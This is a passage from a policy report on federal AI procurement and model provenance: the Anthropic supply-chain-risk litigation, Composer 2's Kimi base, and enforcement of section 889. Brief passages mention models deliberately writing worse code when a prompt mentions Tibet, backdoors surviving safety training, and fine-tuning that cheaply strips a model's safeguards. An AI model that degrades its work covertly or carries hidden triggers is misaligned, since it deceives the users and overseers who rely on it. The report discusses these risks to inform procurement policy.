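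Suppliers provide most of the evidence of compliance. According to Wiley's alert, a contractor must make its best efforts to vet subcontractors and must show compliance through contract terms, subcontractors' attestations and records of its own diligence. It must report a material violation within 72 hours. The government may run automated assessments of the model's bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend its use at any time. Those assessments would reveal something about how the document assistant behaves, but they are not designed to establish which base model it came from.

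### Excluding a supplier as a supply-chain risk

Officials can also exclude a supplier that no statute or regulation names. The Defense Department has such a power under 10 U.S.C. 3252, which dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a globalised technology industry had left military systems open to attack. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Secretary may exclude a source only from supplying national security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command or weapons. There must also be a danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system.

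Before acting, the Secretary must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment by its intelligence chief. The statute does not let the Secretary stop other agencies from using a supplier, or forbid defence contractors from dealing with it in unrelated business.

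FASCSA, the 2018 supply chain act, provides two further powers. One lets the government order agencies to exclude a source or product. The Director of National Intelligence issued the first such order in September 2025, against Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup and security software. The other, in 41 U.S.C. 4713, lets the head of an agency exclude a source from the agency's own purchases. It covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. A company notified of its exclusion has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

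In March 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth used both section 3252 and section 4713 against Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth wanted the department's AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept his terms, and it refused.

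On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and the department's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Emil Michael, an under secretary, gave the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited Anthropic's insistence on its terms, its "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press, and a report that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation.

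The California court ruled for Anthropic on almost all of its claims on 27 August. By then the parties agreed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. A deployed Claude model does not change, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. Anthropic also could not see the department's prompts. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied instead on the argument that it could not trust the company.

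The court found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company due process. It also held that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. The day after the determination, Michael had emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a draft contract and written that they were "very close", which counted against the department.

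The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under FASCSA on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "had ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a risk under the statute (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Much of the disagreement was about the meaning of two verbs. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) says the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, a supplier can fall under the statute without a bad motive, and the court looked at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

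Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who subvert products by deception. She pointed out that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable would count as a risk. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, fears the same result.

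The definition's wording partly supports both sides. Congress applied "maliciously" only to introducing an unwanted function, which suggests that the other acts listed need no malice. But the list begins with "sabotage", and an openly negotiated licence term would be an odd thing to include alongside it. The department has a real interest in not building operations around a product whose maker might object to them, but it can mostly protect that interest by buying from another supplier, which the California court said it was free to do.

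The rulings can partly coexist because the two statutes define risk differently. They conflict on the constitutional claims, since the D.C. Circuit found that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the Constitution either. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the full court would probably grant it, noting that it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The FASCSA exclusion remains in effect in the meantime.

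Nobody in this dispute doubted that Claude's developer was American, and the department's own security agency had cleared the company for top secret work after an 18-month review. The government used a power meant for hidden dangers against the company, although the conduct the department objected to was a condition written into the company's contracts. A contractor therefore can't assume that an American base model is safe from exclusion, and it may need to know the model's licence terms as well as who made it.

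The episode also showed why agencies need an inventory. After the President's announcement, State Department officials had instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). The health department told staff to "understand dependencies" and look for alternatives. Agencies could do these things only for products whose suppliers had told them which model was inside. The document assistant from Virginia might have kept using Claude through a cloud company's API without anyone at the agency noticing.

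### State and foreign rules

American states acted against DeepSeek before Congress did, mostly by restricting their own devices. Texas banned the app from government-issued devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed with similar bans in February. A technology office can enforce such a ban by blocking the app and a few web addresses. The bans address the most direct risk, that a state employee will type confidential information into a service in China, but they do little about a product that a contractor has built on DeepSeek's weights and sells under another name.

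In February 2025, Australia's federal government ordered its departments and agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from their systems and devices. India's finance ministry had told staff in January 2025 to keep AI tools off office computers and devices, regardless of the tools' country of origin, because of the risk to confidential documents. It gave ChatGPT and DeepSeek as examples. If the concern is data leaks, India's rule is more consistent, though the ministry also loses the benefit of the tools.

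China has regulated the base model itself. In February 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee published security requirements for companies that offer generative AI to the public. Companies building on another developer's base model had to use one that the developer had registered with the authorities. The requirement applied to public services, not government procurement, and did not depend on the developer's nationality, but a foreign developer with no business in China would have little reason to register. Chinese officials can check a model against a list of registered models, whereas the American ban names one company and leaves contractors to trace where their models came from.

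### The rules compared

The table sets out what each measure requires of a supplier. "Checks" here means checks on a model's origin, unless the entry states otherwise.

| Rule | What it covers | What the supplier must say | Whether anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 (defence) | AI from DeepSeek, High Flyer and related companies, in department systems and in contractors' work for the department; other covered companies' AI if the Secretary issues guidance | Nothing under the statute itself | The statute provides for no check |
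| Section 6604 (intelligence agencies) | DeepSeek and its successors on the agencies' systems and related ones | Depends on the Director's guidelines | Depends on the Director's guidelines |
| Memorandum M-25-22 | Federal agencies' AI purchases, with a preference for American products | Whatever the agency's solicitation requires | Left to the agency |
| GSA draft, March 2026 (replaced) | AI systems in GSA contracts, with a ban on foreign systems and components | Which AI systems it uses, within 30 days after award | The government could request existing documents |
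| GSA clause, in effect since October 2026 | LLM products that the government buys and that handle its data, with requirements on origin and foreign control | Subcontractors' attestations and records of diligence; a report of any material violation within 72 hours | Mostly the contractor; the government may test the model's behaviour |
| 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Sources that the Secretary excludes from national security systems | Nothing in advance | Officials assess the supplier, and courts can review the decision |
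| FASCSA | Sources or products that officials exclude, by an order to agencies or from one agency's purchases | For published orders, a representation after a reasonable inquiry | Officials assess the supplier; the inquiry needs no audit |
| Device bans in Texas, New York, Virginia and Australia | DeepSeek's app, and in Australia its other products and web services, on government devices | Nothing | Technology staff can block the app and website |

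## When does a modified model still count as the original?

On 19 March 2026 the American company Anysphere released Composer 2, a model that writes and edits software inside Cursor, its coding tool. The launch announcement mentioned "a base model" without naming it. Within hours an independent developer examining Cursor's API traffic found an internal identifier for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI of Beijing had published in January. Anysphere then confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base". The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) described these events in a letter to the company on 29 April.

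In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated the Cursor team and said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting firm Fireworks AI under an "authorized commercial partnership". The companies involved all knew which model Composer 2 was based on, but Cursor's customers, who include more than 50,000 businesses, did not.

Responding to critics, Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the compute (the calculation used in training) behind the final model came from the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). techbird365 (2026), in *Cursor Admits New AI Coding Model Is Built on Moonshot's Kimi*, quotes him adding that this is why its test results are "very different". By that measure, Composer 2 is mostly Cursor's own model. But Anysphere still started with a file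 that Moonshot had made, and the share of compute does not resolve concerns about what that file contains.

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which appeared later that month, names Kimi and describes how Anysphere modified it. Kimi has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. Anysphere continued the pretraining on a large dataset, mostly code. It then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many coding tasks and its better attempts are made more likely. On CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own engineering work, Kimi scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public benchmark, is harder to judge. Composer 2 scored 73.7. Kimi scored 65.1 when Anysphere ran the test, but Moonshot had reported 73.0 for Kimi in its own set-up.

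In their letter, the committees asked Anysphere which other models it had considered, what its staff had written about disclosing the base, and whether anyone had searched the model for backdoors. The technical report lists three candidates for the base, all Chinese: Kimi, Zhipu's GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Of Anysphere's three measures, DeepSeek's model did better than Kimi on keeping track of a long series of edits and predicting the company's private code. Kimi did better on the third, coding knowledge, with 83.2% against 68.9%, and ran efficiently on Anysphere's systems. If Anysphere had chosen DeepSeek, defence contractors who use Cursor would have had to ask whether section 1532, which bans AI developed by DeepSeek, applied to a San Francisco company's product.

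*SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anysphere has since told the committees it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. Composer 2.5, which Anysphere released in May, uses the same Kimi file as Composer 2. Cursor announced at the same time that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI.

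### Chinese bases under American names

Anysphere's choice of a Chinese base was not unusual. Airbnb, for example, uses one fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen to summarise about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees reported in November that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models. In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a report from a commission that advises Congress on China, attributes the spread of Chinese models partly to permissive licences and aggressive pricing.

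None of these figures counts derived models. Download counts also don't show how many people use a model, since a company can download Kimi once and serve a modified version to a million people, while an automated system may download the same file every night. The committees' April letter says the Chinese share of the world's AI workloads rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% a year later, but it cites a post on the blogging site Medium. Payment records would not provide this count either, since neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. An official counting the Chinese models in American products would first have to decide whether Composer 2 counts as Chinese.

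### Four tests

A procurement official could ask who developed the model, whether its training began from another model's weights, how much of the total training compute was new, or whether the model still behaves like the original. Composer 2 counts as American under some of these tests and Chinese under others.

Section 1532 bans models according to who developed them. The text in AGORA covers "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by" DeepSeek. Grammatically, "developed by" applies to the successor as well, so the ban covers DeepSeek's next model but not one that an American company makes from DeepSeek's weights. On that reading, a defence contractor could lawfully use a version of Composer with a DeepSeek base. A government lawyer might reply that anyone who runs such a model is still using what DeepSeek developed, even if an American company trained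 it further. Both readings are plausible, so a cautious contractor would have to follow the stricter one.

The definition could also cover too much, because it counts certain "techniques" as artificial intelligence. Anysphere trained Composer 2 with a variant of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek's researchers introduced. Under a very literal reading, a model could therefore count as containing DeepSeek's AI even if it contains none of DeepSeek's weights. Congress is very unlikely to have meant to ban a published method.

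Composer 2 is a descendant of Kimi under the weights test, because its training started from Kimi's weights. Anysphere updated all the parameters and added some layers to make the model respond faster, so the two files might have few identical numbers. The company that did the training still knows which model it started from, and outsiders can sometimes detect this in the weights. Section 1532 doesn't mention weights, though Congress could have settled the matter by adding "or any model derived from its weights". The drawback of this test is that no amount of retraining changes the result. A company that retrained a DeepSeek model for ten years would still have a DeepSeek model, even if little of the original behaviour remained.

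Under a test based on compute, a model's origin would count for less as developers trained it further. Anysphere made both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi file, but such a test could treat them differently. Section 1532 has no compute threshold, but it sets a 20% threshold for High Flyer's stake in other companies. Suppose Congress had applied the same figure to training compute, and Kimi were a DeepSeek model. Composer 2 would fall under the ban, because about 25% of its compute came from the base. Composer 2.5 would not, because Anysphere's own training made up 85% of the total, according to handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*.

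Compute is also a poor measure of how much a model has changed. During Composer 2's reinforcement learning, each step changed the trillion-parameter model's weights so little that Anysphere could send the difference in a few gigabytes. There were many steps, but a supplier could use a lot of compute on such training without changing anything the government worries about. The agency would also have to trust the supplier's figure for its own compute and its estimate of the base developer's compute.

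Behaviour is closest to what the buyer cares about. In the foreword to the November report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner write that renamed models each carry "the original model's training and behavior". But their own evidence shows that some behaviour is cheap to remove. Bot Mutiny reports that Zhipu's newest open-weight model refused roughly 95% of requests in a test of its safeguards, and between 3% and 6% after modifications that cost an estimated $4,400. Backdoors can last longer. Hubinger and colleagues found that standard safety training failed to remove the ones they had built into their models. A buyer therefore can't tell from the amount of training which behaviours have survived.

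Somebody would have to test for each behaviour separately. Anysphere's published tests measure coding skill, code quality and how well the model follows instructions. They don't measure whether Composer 2 repeats Chinese government talking points when a user writes in Chinese, or writes worse code when a prompt mentions Tibet, as DeepSeek-R1 did. Robinson's argument from test results has the same weakness, because a model can become much more skilled without losing its other behaviours. The ban in Section 1532 doesn't depend on behaviour, so a DeepSeek model that passed every safety test would still be banned.

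For a disclosure rule, the weights test seems the best of the four. A supplier can answer it with a name, and the buyer can use the name to decide what to test. A ban based on the same test would be clear but severe, since it would treat a model retrained for ten years the same as one fine-tuned in an afternoon. In Bot Mutiny's paraphrase, the committees have recommended barring "Chinese-developed" models from federal systems and contract work. If Congress adopts that phrase without defining it, Composer 2's status will be as uncertain as a DeepSeek-based model's is under section 1532.

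### Substantial transformation

Customs officials have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. For purchases covered by the Trade Agreements Act of 1979, agencies may buy only products of the United States or designated countries, which do not include China or India. When a product contains materials from several countries, the law assigns it to the country where those materials were "substantially transformed" into a new article with a different "name, character, or use".

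In August 2025 U.S. Customs and Border Protection applied this rule to FLY Server, a program that moves files into Microsoft's online services. Its *Notice of Issuance of Final Determination Concerning FLY Server* (2025) reports that, measured in working hours, teams in China did 80% of the programming and 32% of all the work. An American team then compiled the program, converting the source code that people write into object code that a computer can run. The agency ruled that the last substantial transformation took place in the United States, because compiling had changed the name from source code to object code, the character from computer code to finished software, and the use from instructions to an executable program.

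U.S. Customs and Border Protection had reached the same result in May for a product with a more sensitive purpose, Unifyia's software for managing identities and login credentials for the US government. A team in India wrote 80% of the source code and an American team compiled it, according to the agency's *Country of Origin of Unifyia Platform Software* (2025). In both cases, Customs left the purchasing agency to decide whether the software also qualified as a "U.S.-made end product".

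These rulings make sense as trade policy, which governs what countries' industries may sell to the government, but they are much less useful for security. If a programmer in China or India had written a backdoor into the source code, compiling it in Virginia would have preserved the backdoor and made the product eligible for sale.

It is unclear how the rule would apply to a model. Published weights need no compiling and run immediately with suitable software, so fine-tuning looks more like adapting a finished product. In 2017 the customs agency considered a visitor management system that combined application software with computers, printers and an ID scanner made in China. It held that installing the software did not substantially transform the equipment, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software Application Insufficient to Substantially Transform Existing Hardware Components* (2017). The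 software gave the scanner a specific use, but it was already a scanner. By the same reasoning, training by an American company to summarise benefit claims would not substantially transform a language model from China, because it was already a language model.

Anysphere would have a better argument. It sells Composer 2 as a separate product, after training that took up most of the compute and greatly improved the model's results on Cursor's kind of work. But Kimi could already write code, so the use has not changed much, and if a new name were enough, every renamed copy would qualify. It is also unclear where the transformation took place, because clusters in both the United States and Europe generated the model's attempts at the coding tasks during training. A customs official could reasonably decide the case either way.

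### The European one-third threshold

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as complying with European copyright law. The European Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and took more than 10²³ floating point operations (FLOP, basic arithmetic steps) to train. Because many companies modify other developers' models, the Commission had to say when a modifier also becomes a provider.

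Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose AI model counts as a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

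A modifier becomes a provider when the compute used for the modification (*M*) is more than a third of the compute that went into the base (*B*). This is equivalent to the base's share of the total compute, *B*/(*B* + *M*), being below 75%.

For Composer 2, the share is about 25%, so *M* is three times *B*, or nine times the threshold. For Composer 2.5, the share is 15%, so *M* is about 5.7 times *B*, or 17 times the threshold. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives Robinson's figure as a quarter of the pretraining instead of a quarter of all compute. If that is right, *M* is even larger, because *M* also includes the reinforcement learning.

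If Anysphere offers Composer 2 in the EU, it is thus well past the threshold at which the Commission would treat it as a provider. The model's weights still descend from Kimi, but the threshold determines who is responsible for a model, not where it came from. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the modifier's duties are limited to the modification. The threshold also applies only to downstream companies. If Moonshot itself had tripled Kimi's training, the Commission would have regarded the result as the same model, even if its weights were identical to Composer 2's.

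A modifier often won't know how much compute the original developer used. According to Freshfields, a modifier that cannot estimate the amount instead uses a threshold of one third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the base model is in the systemic-risk category, which covers the most advanced models, or one third of 10²³ FLOP if it is not. The first threshold is a hundred times the second, so the modifier still needs to know the base model's category.

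Applied mechanically to procurement, the criterion would miss important changes. If three companies in turn each added 30% of the original's compute, none would exceed the one-third threshold, although the original would account for only 53% of the final model's compute. Training that costs $4,400 can remove nearly all of a leading model's safeguards while using far less than a third of the model's original compute. The Commission calls its criterion indicative, which leaves room to treat such a change as significant, but a contracting officer working from a checklist might not think to do so.

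### Copies, mixtures and imitations

Fine-tuning is only one way to make a new model from an old one. The table applies the four tests to models that an American company might make from a DeepSeek model.

| New model | Developer | DeepSeek's weights carried over? | Added compute above a third? | Behaves like the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | DeepSeek, in substance | Yes, at lower precision | No | Mostly |
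| Light fine-tune on government forms | Open to dispute | Yes | No | Mostly, apart from the new task |
| Retraining on the scale of Composer 2 | The American company | Yes, as a starting point | Yes | Only testing can show |
| Merge with an American model | Several companies | In part | No, if the company only averages weights | Only testing can show |
| Student trained on DeepSeek's outputs | The American company | No, if it began from other weights | The test doesn't fit, since nobody modified DeepSeek's model | In the skills it learned |

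The quantised copy clearly still counts as the original. None of the tests gives a reason to treat it as a new model, and a ban would be worthless if a contractor could avoid it by storing the weights at lower precision.

A company that merges models by averaging their weights can give DeepSeek's weights half the influence, or a tenth. Any cut-off for counting the result as a DeepSeek model would be arbitrary, because a tenth of the influence does not necessarily carry a tenth of the risk. A disclosure rule avoids the need for a cut-off by requiring the supplier to list every model that went into the merge.

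Distillation is the hardest to define, because the student model may share none of the teacher's weights, and it has become the main American complaint against Chinese developers. According to the committees' letter, leading American laboratories accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with American models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The laboratories compete with the companies they accused, but the government has since made a broader accusation. In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run distillation campaigns on an industrial scale, probably with their government's knowledge, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the House report. In April, China's foreign ministry had called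 similar claims from the White House groundless, Broadband Breakfast reported.

If a teacher model counts as a parent and these accusations are true, then Kimi, which supplied the weights for an American product, is itself partly descended from American models. A rule that preferred American ancestry might then have to give Kimi some credit, which officials in Washington would not want. If a teacher doesn't count, an American company could train a student model on DeepSeek's outputs and sell it to the Pentagon as a model with no DeepSeek ancestry.

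The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) accepts that distillation can be a legitimate technique but says that fraudulent accounts and evasion of access limits raise "serious concerns about model provenance". Fraud matters for deciding whom to punish, but it doesn't affect what the student model learned, since the same outputs would produce the same model whether the developer paid for them or stole them. A provenance record that listed only the teacher models that were distilled illicitly would be incomplete, and it would require suppliers to accuse themselves.

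Representative Bill Huizenga's proposed legislation avoids the question of a model's ancestry by targeting conduct. The government would have to name Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models by querying them, and consider sanctioning those organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). Investigators would still have to separate improper queries from the many legitimate ones, a difficulty O'Brien describes in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*.

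A buyer worried about hidden traits has most reason to ask about a teacher that shares a base with the student, because Cloud and colleagues found that subliminal transfer generally depended on a shared base. A student with a different base can still learn whatever its teacher's answers openly show, including a political slant. The buyer would want to know about both kinds of teacher, but the supplier may not know about either. Anysphere could have named Kimi on the day of the launch, but it could have named Kimi's teachers only if Moonshot had disclosed them, and a developer accused of fraud has good reason not to.

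## How well were earlier bans on named suppliers enforced, and how were they evaded?

Sellers were hiding the origin of other products from federal buyers long before anyone relabelled a language model. Much of the evidence on how they did it and how often the government noticed concerns section 889 of the defence act for fiscal year 2019. Congress passed it in 2018 to keep five Chinese companies' equipment out of federal agencies, which makes it the nearest precedent for section 1532's ban on DeepSeek.

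### Five companies and two prohibitions

Huawei and ZTE make equipment for telephone networks, Hytera makes two-way radios, and Hikvision and Dahua make surveillance cameras. The ban also covers their subsidiaries and affiliates, and any other company that the Secretary of Defense reasonably believes is connected to the Chinese government.

Lawyers call the main prohibitions Part A and Part B. Part A, which took effect on 13 August 2019, bars agencies from buying a system that uses the five companies' products as a "substantial or essential component", meaning one the system needs to function or perform properly. The ban also applies to "critical technology", which other regulations list. A component can be essential however small a part of the system it is. For example, a surveillance system that depends on one Huawei router to send its pictures is banned even if an American company made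 everything else. If Congress copied this wording for AI, a base model would be an essential component of the document assistant from Virginia, because the assistant could not produce a sentence without one.

Part B took effect a year later and covers the equipment contractors use, even if they never use it on government work. Judge Silfen (2025) of the Court of Federal Claims remarks in *The QED Group LLC v. The United States* that this might surprise a contractor. If the company in Virginia had Hikvision cameras in its own car park, and its security system could not work without them, no agency could give it a contract without a waiver, although the cameras have nothing to do with the document assistant. Section 1532 is narrower, since it bars contractors from using DeepSeek only when they are performing a defence contract.

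Another rule bars agencies from spending grant and loan money on the equipment. Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that state and local governments regularly receive such money, so the ban applies to much of what a town's police department buys.

Under section 889, the head of an agency could grant a contractor a one-time waiver, given a compelling justification and a plan to phase out the equipment. That power has since expired, but the Director of National Intelligence can still grant waivers in the interest of national security and need not require a phase-out plan. Section 889 also lets agencies keep using equipment they bought before the ban, whereas section 1532 requires the Defense Department to remove DeepSeek from its systems.

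### What six departments could see

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on how much banned equipment the government still had. The report, *Telecommunications* (2026), covers the departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury, all of which have intelligence offices.

All six departments had searched their inventories of computer hardware and scanned their networks with software that identifies connected devices. Most said their scans covered between 76% and 100% of their network equipment. Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury had also searched purchasing records, and only the Defense Department had sent people to inspect the equipment. A scan cannot find a camera that isn't connected, and it may miss classified networks and phones that connect only occasionally. Purchasing records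 include unconnected devices but may not show where they are, and inspecting buildings takes a lot of staff time.

The Departments of Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury told GAO that none of their searches since 2019 had found banned equipment on their networks. In December 2025, the Energy Department found one possible device, which its officials thought might be a false match. The Defense Department found three that month and confirmed that nobody could reach them from outside while it worked to remove them.

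Some departments also had banned equipment that was not connected to their networks. The Department of Justice uses banned mobile phones, under waivers, in countries where no other phones work with the local networks. It forbids agents to connect the phones to its systems and tells them not to discuss sensitive operations on the phones. The Treasury had analogue cameras in one building and was replacing them.

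The Defense Department's own search in 2019 had found far more, about 1,500 networked devices that it considered banned. Roughly a fifth of these, over 300 cameras and recorders, were made by the five companies that section 889 names. Staff found the rest because the department's intelligence office had also told them to look for equipment from companies on its list of subsidiaries and affiliates, and from several manufacturers that had disclosed that some of their products fell under the ban.

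The department judged that over 40% of the devices from the named companies posed a high risk, because they were in secure spaces. Officials spent the spring of 2021 discussing what to do about them, failed to agree, and did nothing. The inventory had also found more than 1,000 devices from these companies on stand-alone networks. In August 2025 the department did not know whether it was still using those devices, although one official thought it had replaced most.

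The fall from 300 devices to three could be a real success, but the two searches were very different. Outdoor cameras last about five years, section 889 stops the department from renewing service contracts for banned ones, and a newer security programme requires the department's offices to identify every device on the network. In the 2019 search, staff often inspected cameras in person, but only 17 of the department's 46 components took part. The department estimated that those 17 were responsible for over 75% of the relevant spaces. The December 2025 scan covered only the perimeter of the department's network.

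GAO also asked the six departments to look only for the five named companies. It left out subsidiaries and affiliates because nobody publishes an authoritative list of them. A 2019 search for only those five names would have missed about 1,200 of the 1,500 networked devices.

A department that reports finding no banned equipment may have obeyed the ban, or it may be unable to recognise the equipment. An auditor could begin to distinguish these cases by opening a sample of devices from other brands and identifying the boards inside, but the searches GAO describes did not include this step. There is some reason for suspicion, because *The Intercept* found in 2021 that the military had kept buying Dahua cameras despite the ban, according to 404 Media's *New Jersey Used COVID Relief Funds to Buy Banned Chinese Surveillance Cameras*.

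Homeland Security officials told GAO that manufacturers were reluctant to share supply chain details, so the department could not always tell what was inside devices it already owned. Officials also warned that a list of affiliates would soon be out of date because companies change their names and buy and sell subsidiaries. But even an outdated list would have been useful. The Defense Department had one in 2019, and it helped raise the count fivefold.

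### Taking the bidder's word

GAO also decides bid protests, in which a losing bidder challenges an award. GAO's *Sierra7, Inc.; V3Gate, LLC* (2023) concerns the Department of Veterans Affairs' purchase of personal computers. One of the winners, AATD, quoted $423 million for machines made by the Chinese company Lenovo and stated that it would not supply banned equipment. V3Gate, which lost, argued that Lenovo's links to the Chinese government were well known and that the department should have investigated.

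GAO rejected V3Gate's protest. A contracting officer may rely on a bidder's representation unless there is "reason to question" it, and GAO found no such reason. V3Gate had cited warnings about Lenovo in a 2019 report by the Defense Department's inspector general and in alerts from Homeland Security, but GAO said nothing showed that the contracting officer knew or should have known of them.

GAO was probably right about the computers, since Lenovo was not on any exclusion list. But its reasoning gives contracting officers little incentive to read other departments' warnings. According to Washington Technology's *Are agencies doing enough to enforce Section 889?* (2023), the procurement lawyer Lucas Hanback concluded that a protester must now find something in the winning proposal that contradicts the representation. A seller who hides a product's origin is unlikely to reveal it in the proposal.

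PubKGroup, a news service on government contracts, describes a case in which an agency rejected a company's proposal because the company had ticked the wrong box on the section 889 form. GAO held that the agency had no duty to ask whether the company had made a mistake.

Q2 Impact also lost, although it answered truthfully. The company evaluated foreign aid work in Egypt, where every telephone network uses banned equipment, and it was covered by a waiver from the Director of National Intelligence. When it applied to join a large GSA contract, it said it would supply no banned equipment but disclosed that it used some in Egypt. GSA removed the proposal without scoring it, although the company claimed 38 qualifying credits, two more than it needed. GAO denied the company's protest, but in 2025 Silfen ruled that GSA had misread the law, because section 889 does not make a company with such a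 waiver ineligible for other agencies' contracts.

A bidder who answers "does not" is therefore accepted without a check, while one who discloses a problem may have to sue. An AI contractor who found the base-model field empty would have the same incentive to answer "does not".

The threat of liability is supposed to discourage false answers. Kim predicted in *Mind Your Due Diligence*, a 2022 article in the *Public Contract Law Journal*, that section 889 would lead to investigations under the False Claims Act, because its key terms were vague and the checks it required were too onerous to keep up. Since then, no settlement or judgment under the Act over a section 889 representation appears to have become public. Other cases may exist, because whistleblowers' suits begin under seal.

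The Justice Department has settled cases in related areas. In May 2026, two Canadian steel companies and their president agreed to pay $19 million over allegations that they misstated where their steel came from and avoided import duties, as Subject to Inquiry's *Canadian Steel Companies and Owner to Pay $19M* (2026) reports. In September, Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay about $2 million over cybersecurity requirements in a defence contract, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act*.

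The steel case shows that a false statement of origin can lead to liability, but customs cases are easier for the government because importers declare the origin of their shipments and the unpaid duty is a definite loss to claim. A contractor accused under section 889 can reply that it only had to check its own files and that nothing in them mentioned Hikvision.

### American flags on Chinese cameras

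Aventura Technologies, a security equipment company in Commack, New York, told customers that it made its products at its headquarters, but it imported most of them from China. The scheme ran from 2006 until November 2019, when prosecutors charged the company and seven current and former employees (Department of Justice, *Aventura Technologies, Inc. and its Senior Management Charged with Fraud, Money Laundering*, 2019). All seven later pleaded guilty. The company pleaded guilty in March 2024 and agreed to dissolve.

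The IRS's *Aventura Technologies, Inc. pleads guilty to wire fraud and illegal importation* (2024) puts Aventura's sales at more than $112 million between 2008 and 2019, including over $20 million in federal contracts. Newsday reports sales of $88 million for 2010 to 2019, including $20 million from government contracts. The shorter period may explain the difference.

Most of these sales took place before section 889 came into force, and Aventura committed the fraud by making false claims about where it made its goods. But GAO found that the company had colluded with one of the firms section 889 covers. Treasury officials told GAO they learned of the banned cameras in their buildings through the criminal investigation. Aventura's customers included the Internal Revenue Service, part of the Treasury, according to TIGTA's *Aventura Technologies Purported Owner Pleads Guilty to Charges* (2024).

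Aventura hid the Chinese origin of its cameras in several ways. Some cameras left China already marked with its logo, an American flag and "Made in USA". According to a prosecutor's statement reported by Courthouse News, warehouse staff deliberately removed the shipping labels from incoming goods. Visitors to the headquarters saw a fake laboratory. Jack Cabasso, who ran the company, sent a potential distributor in Qatar a photograph of a Chinese manufacturer's factory in Hangzhou and presented it as Aventura's assembly line.

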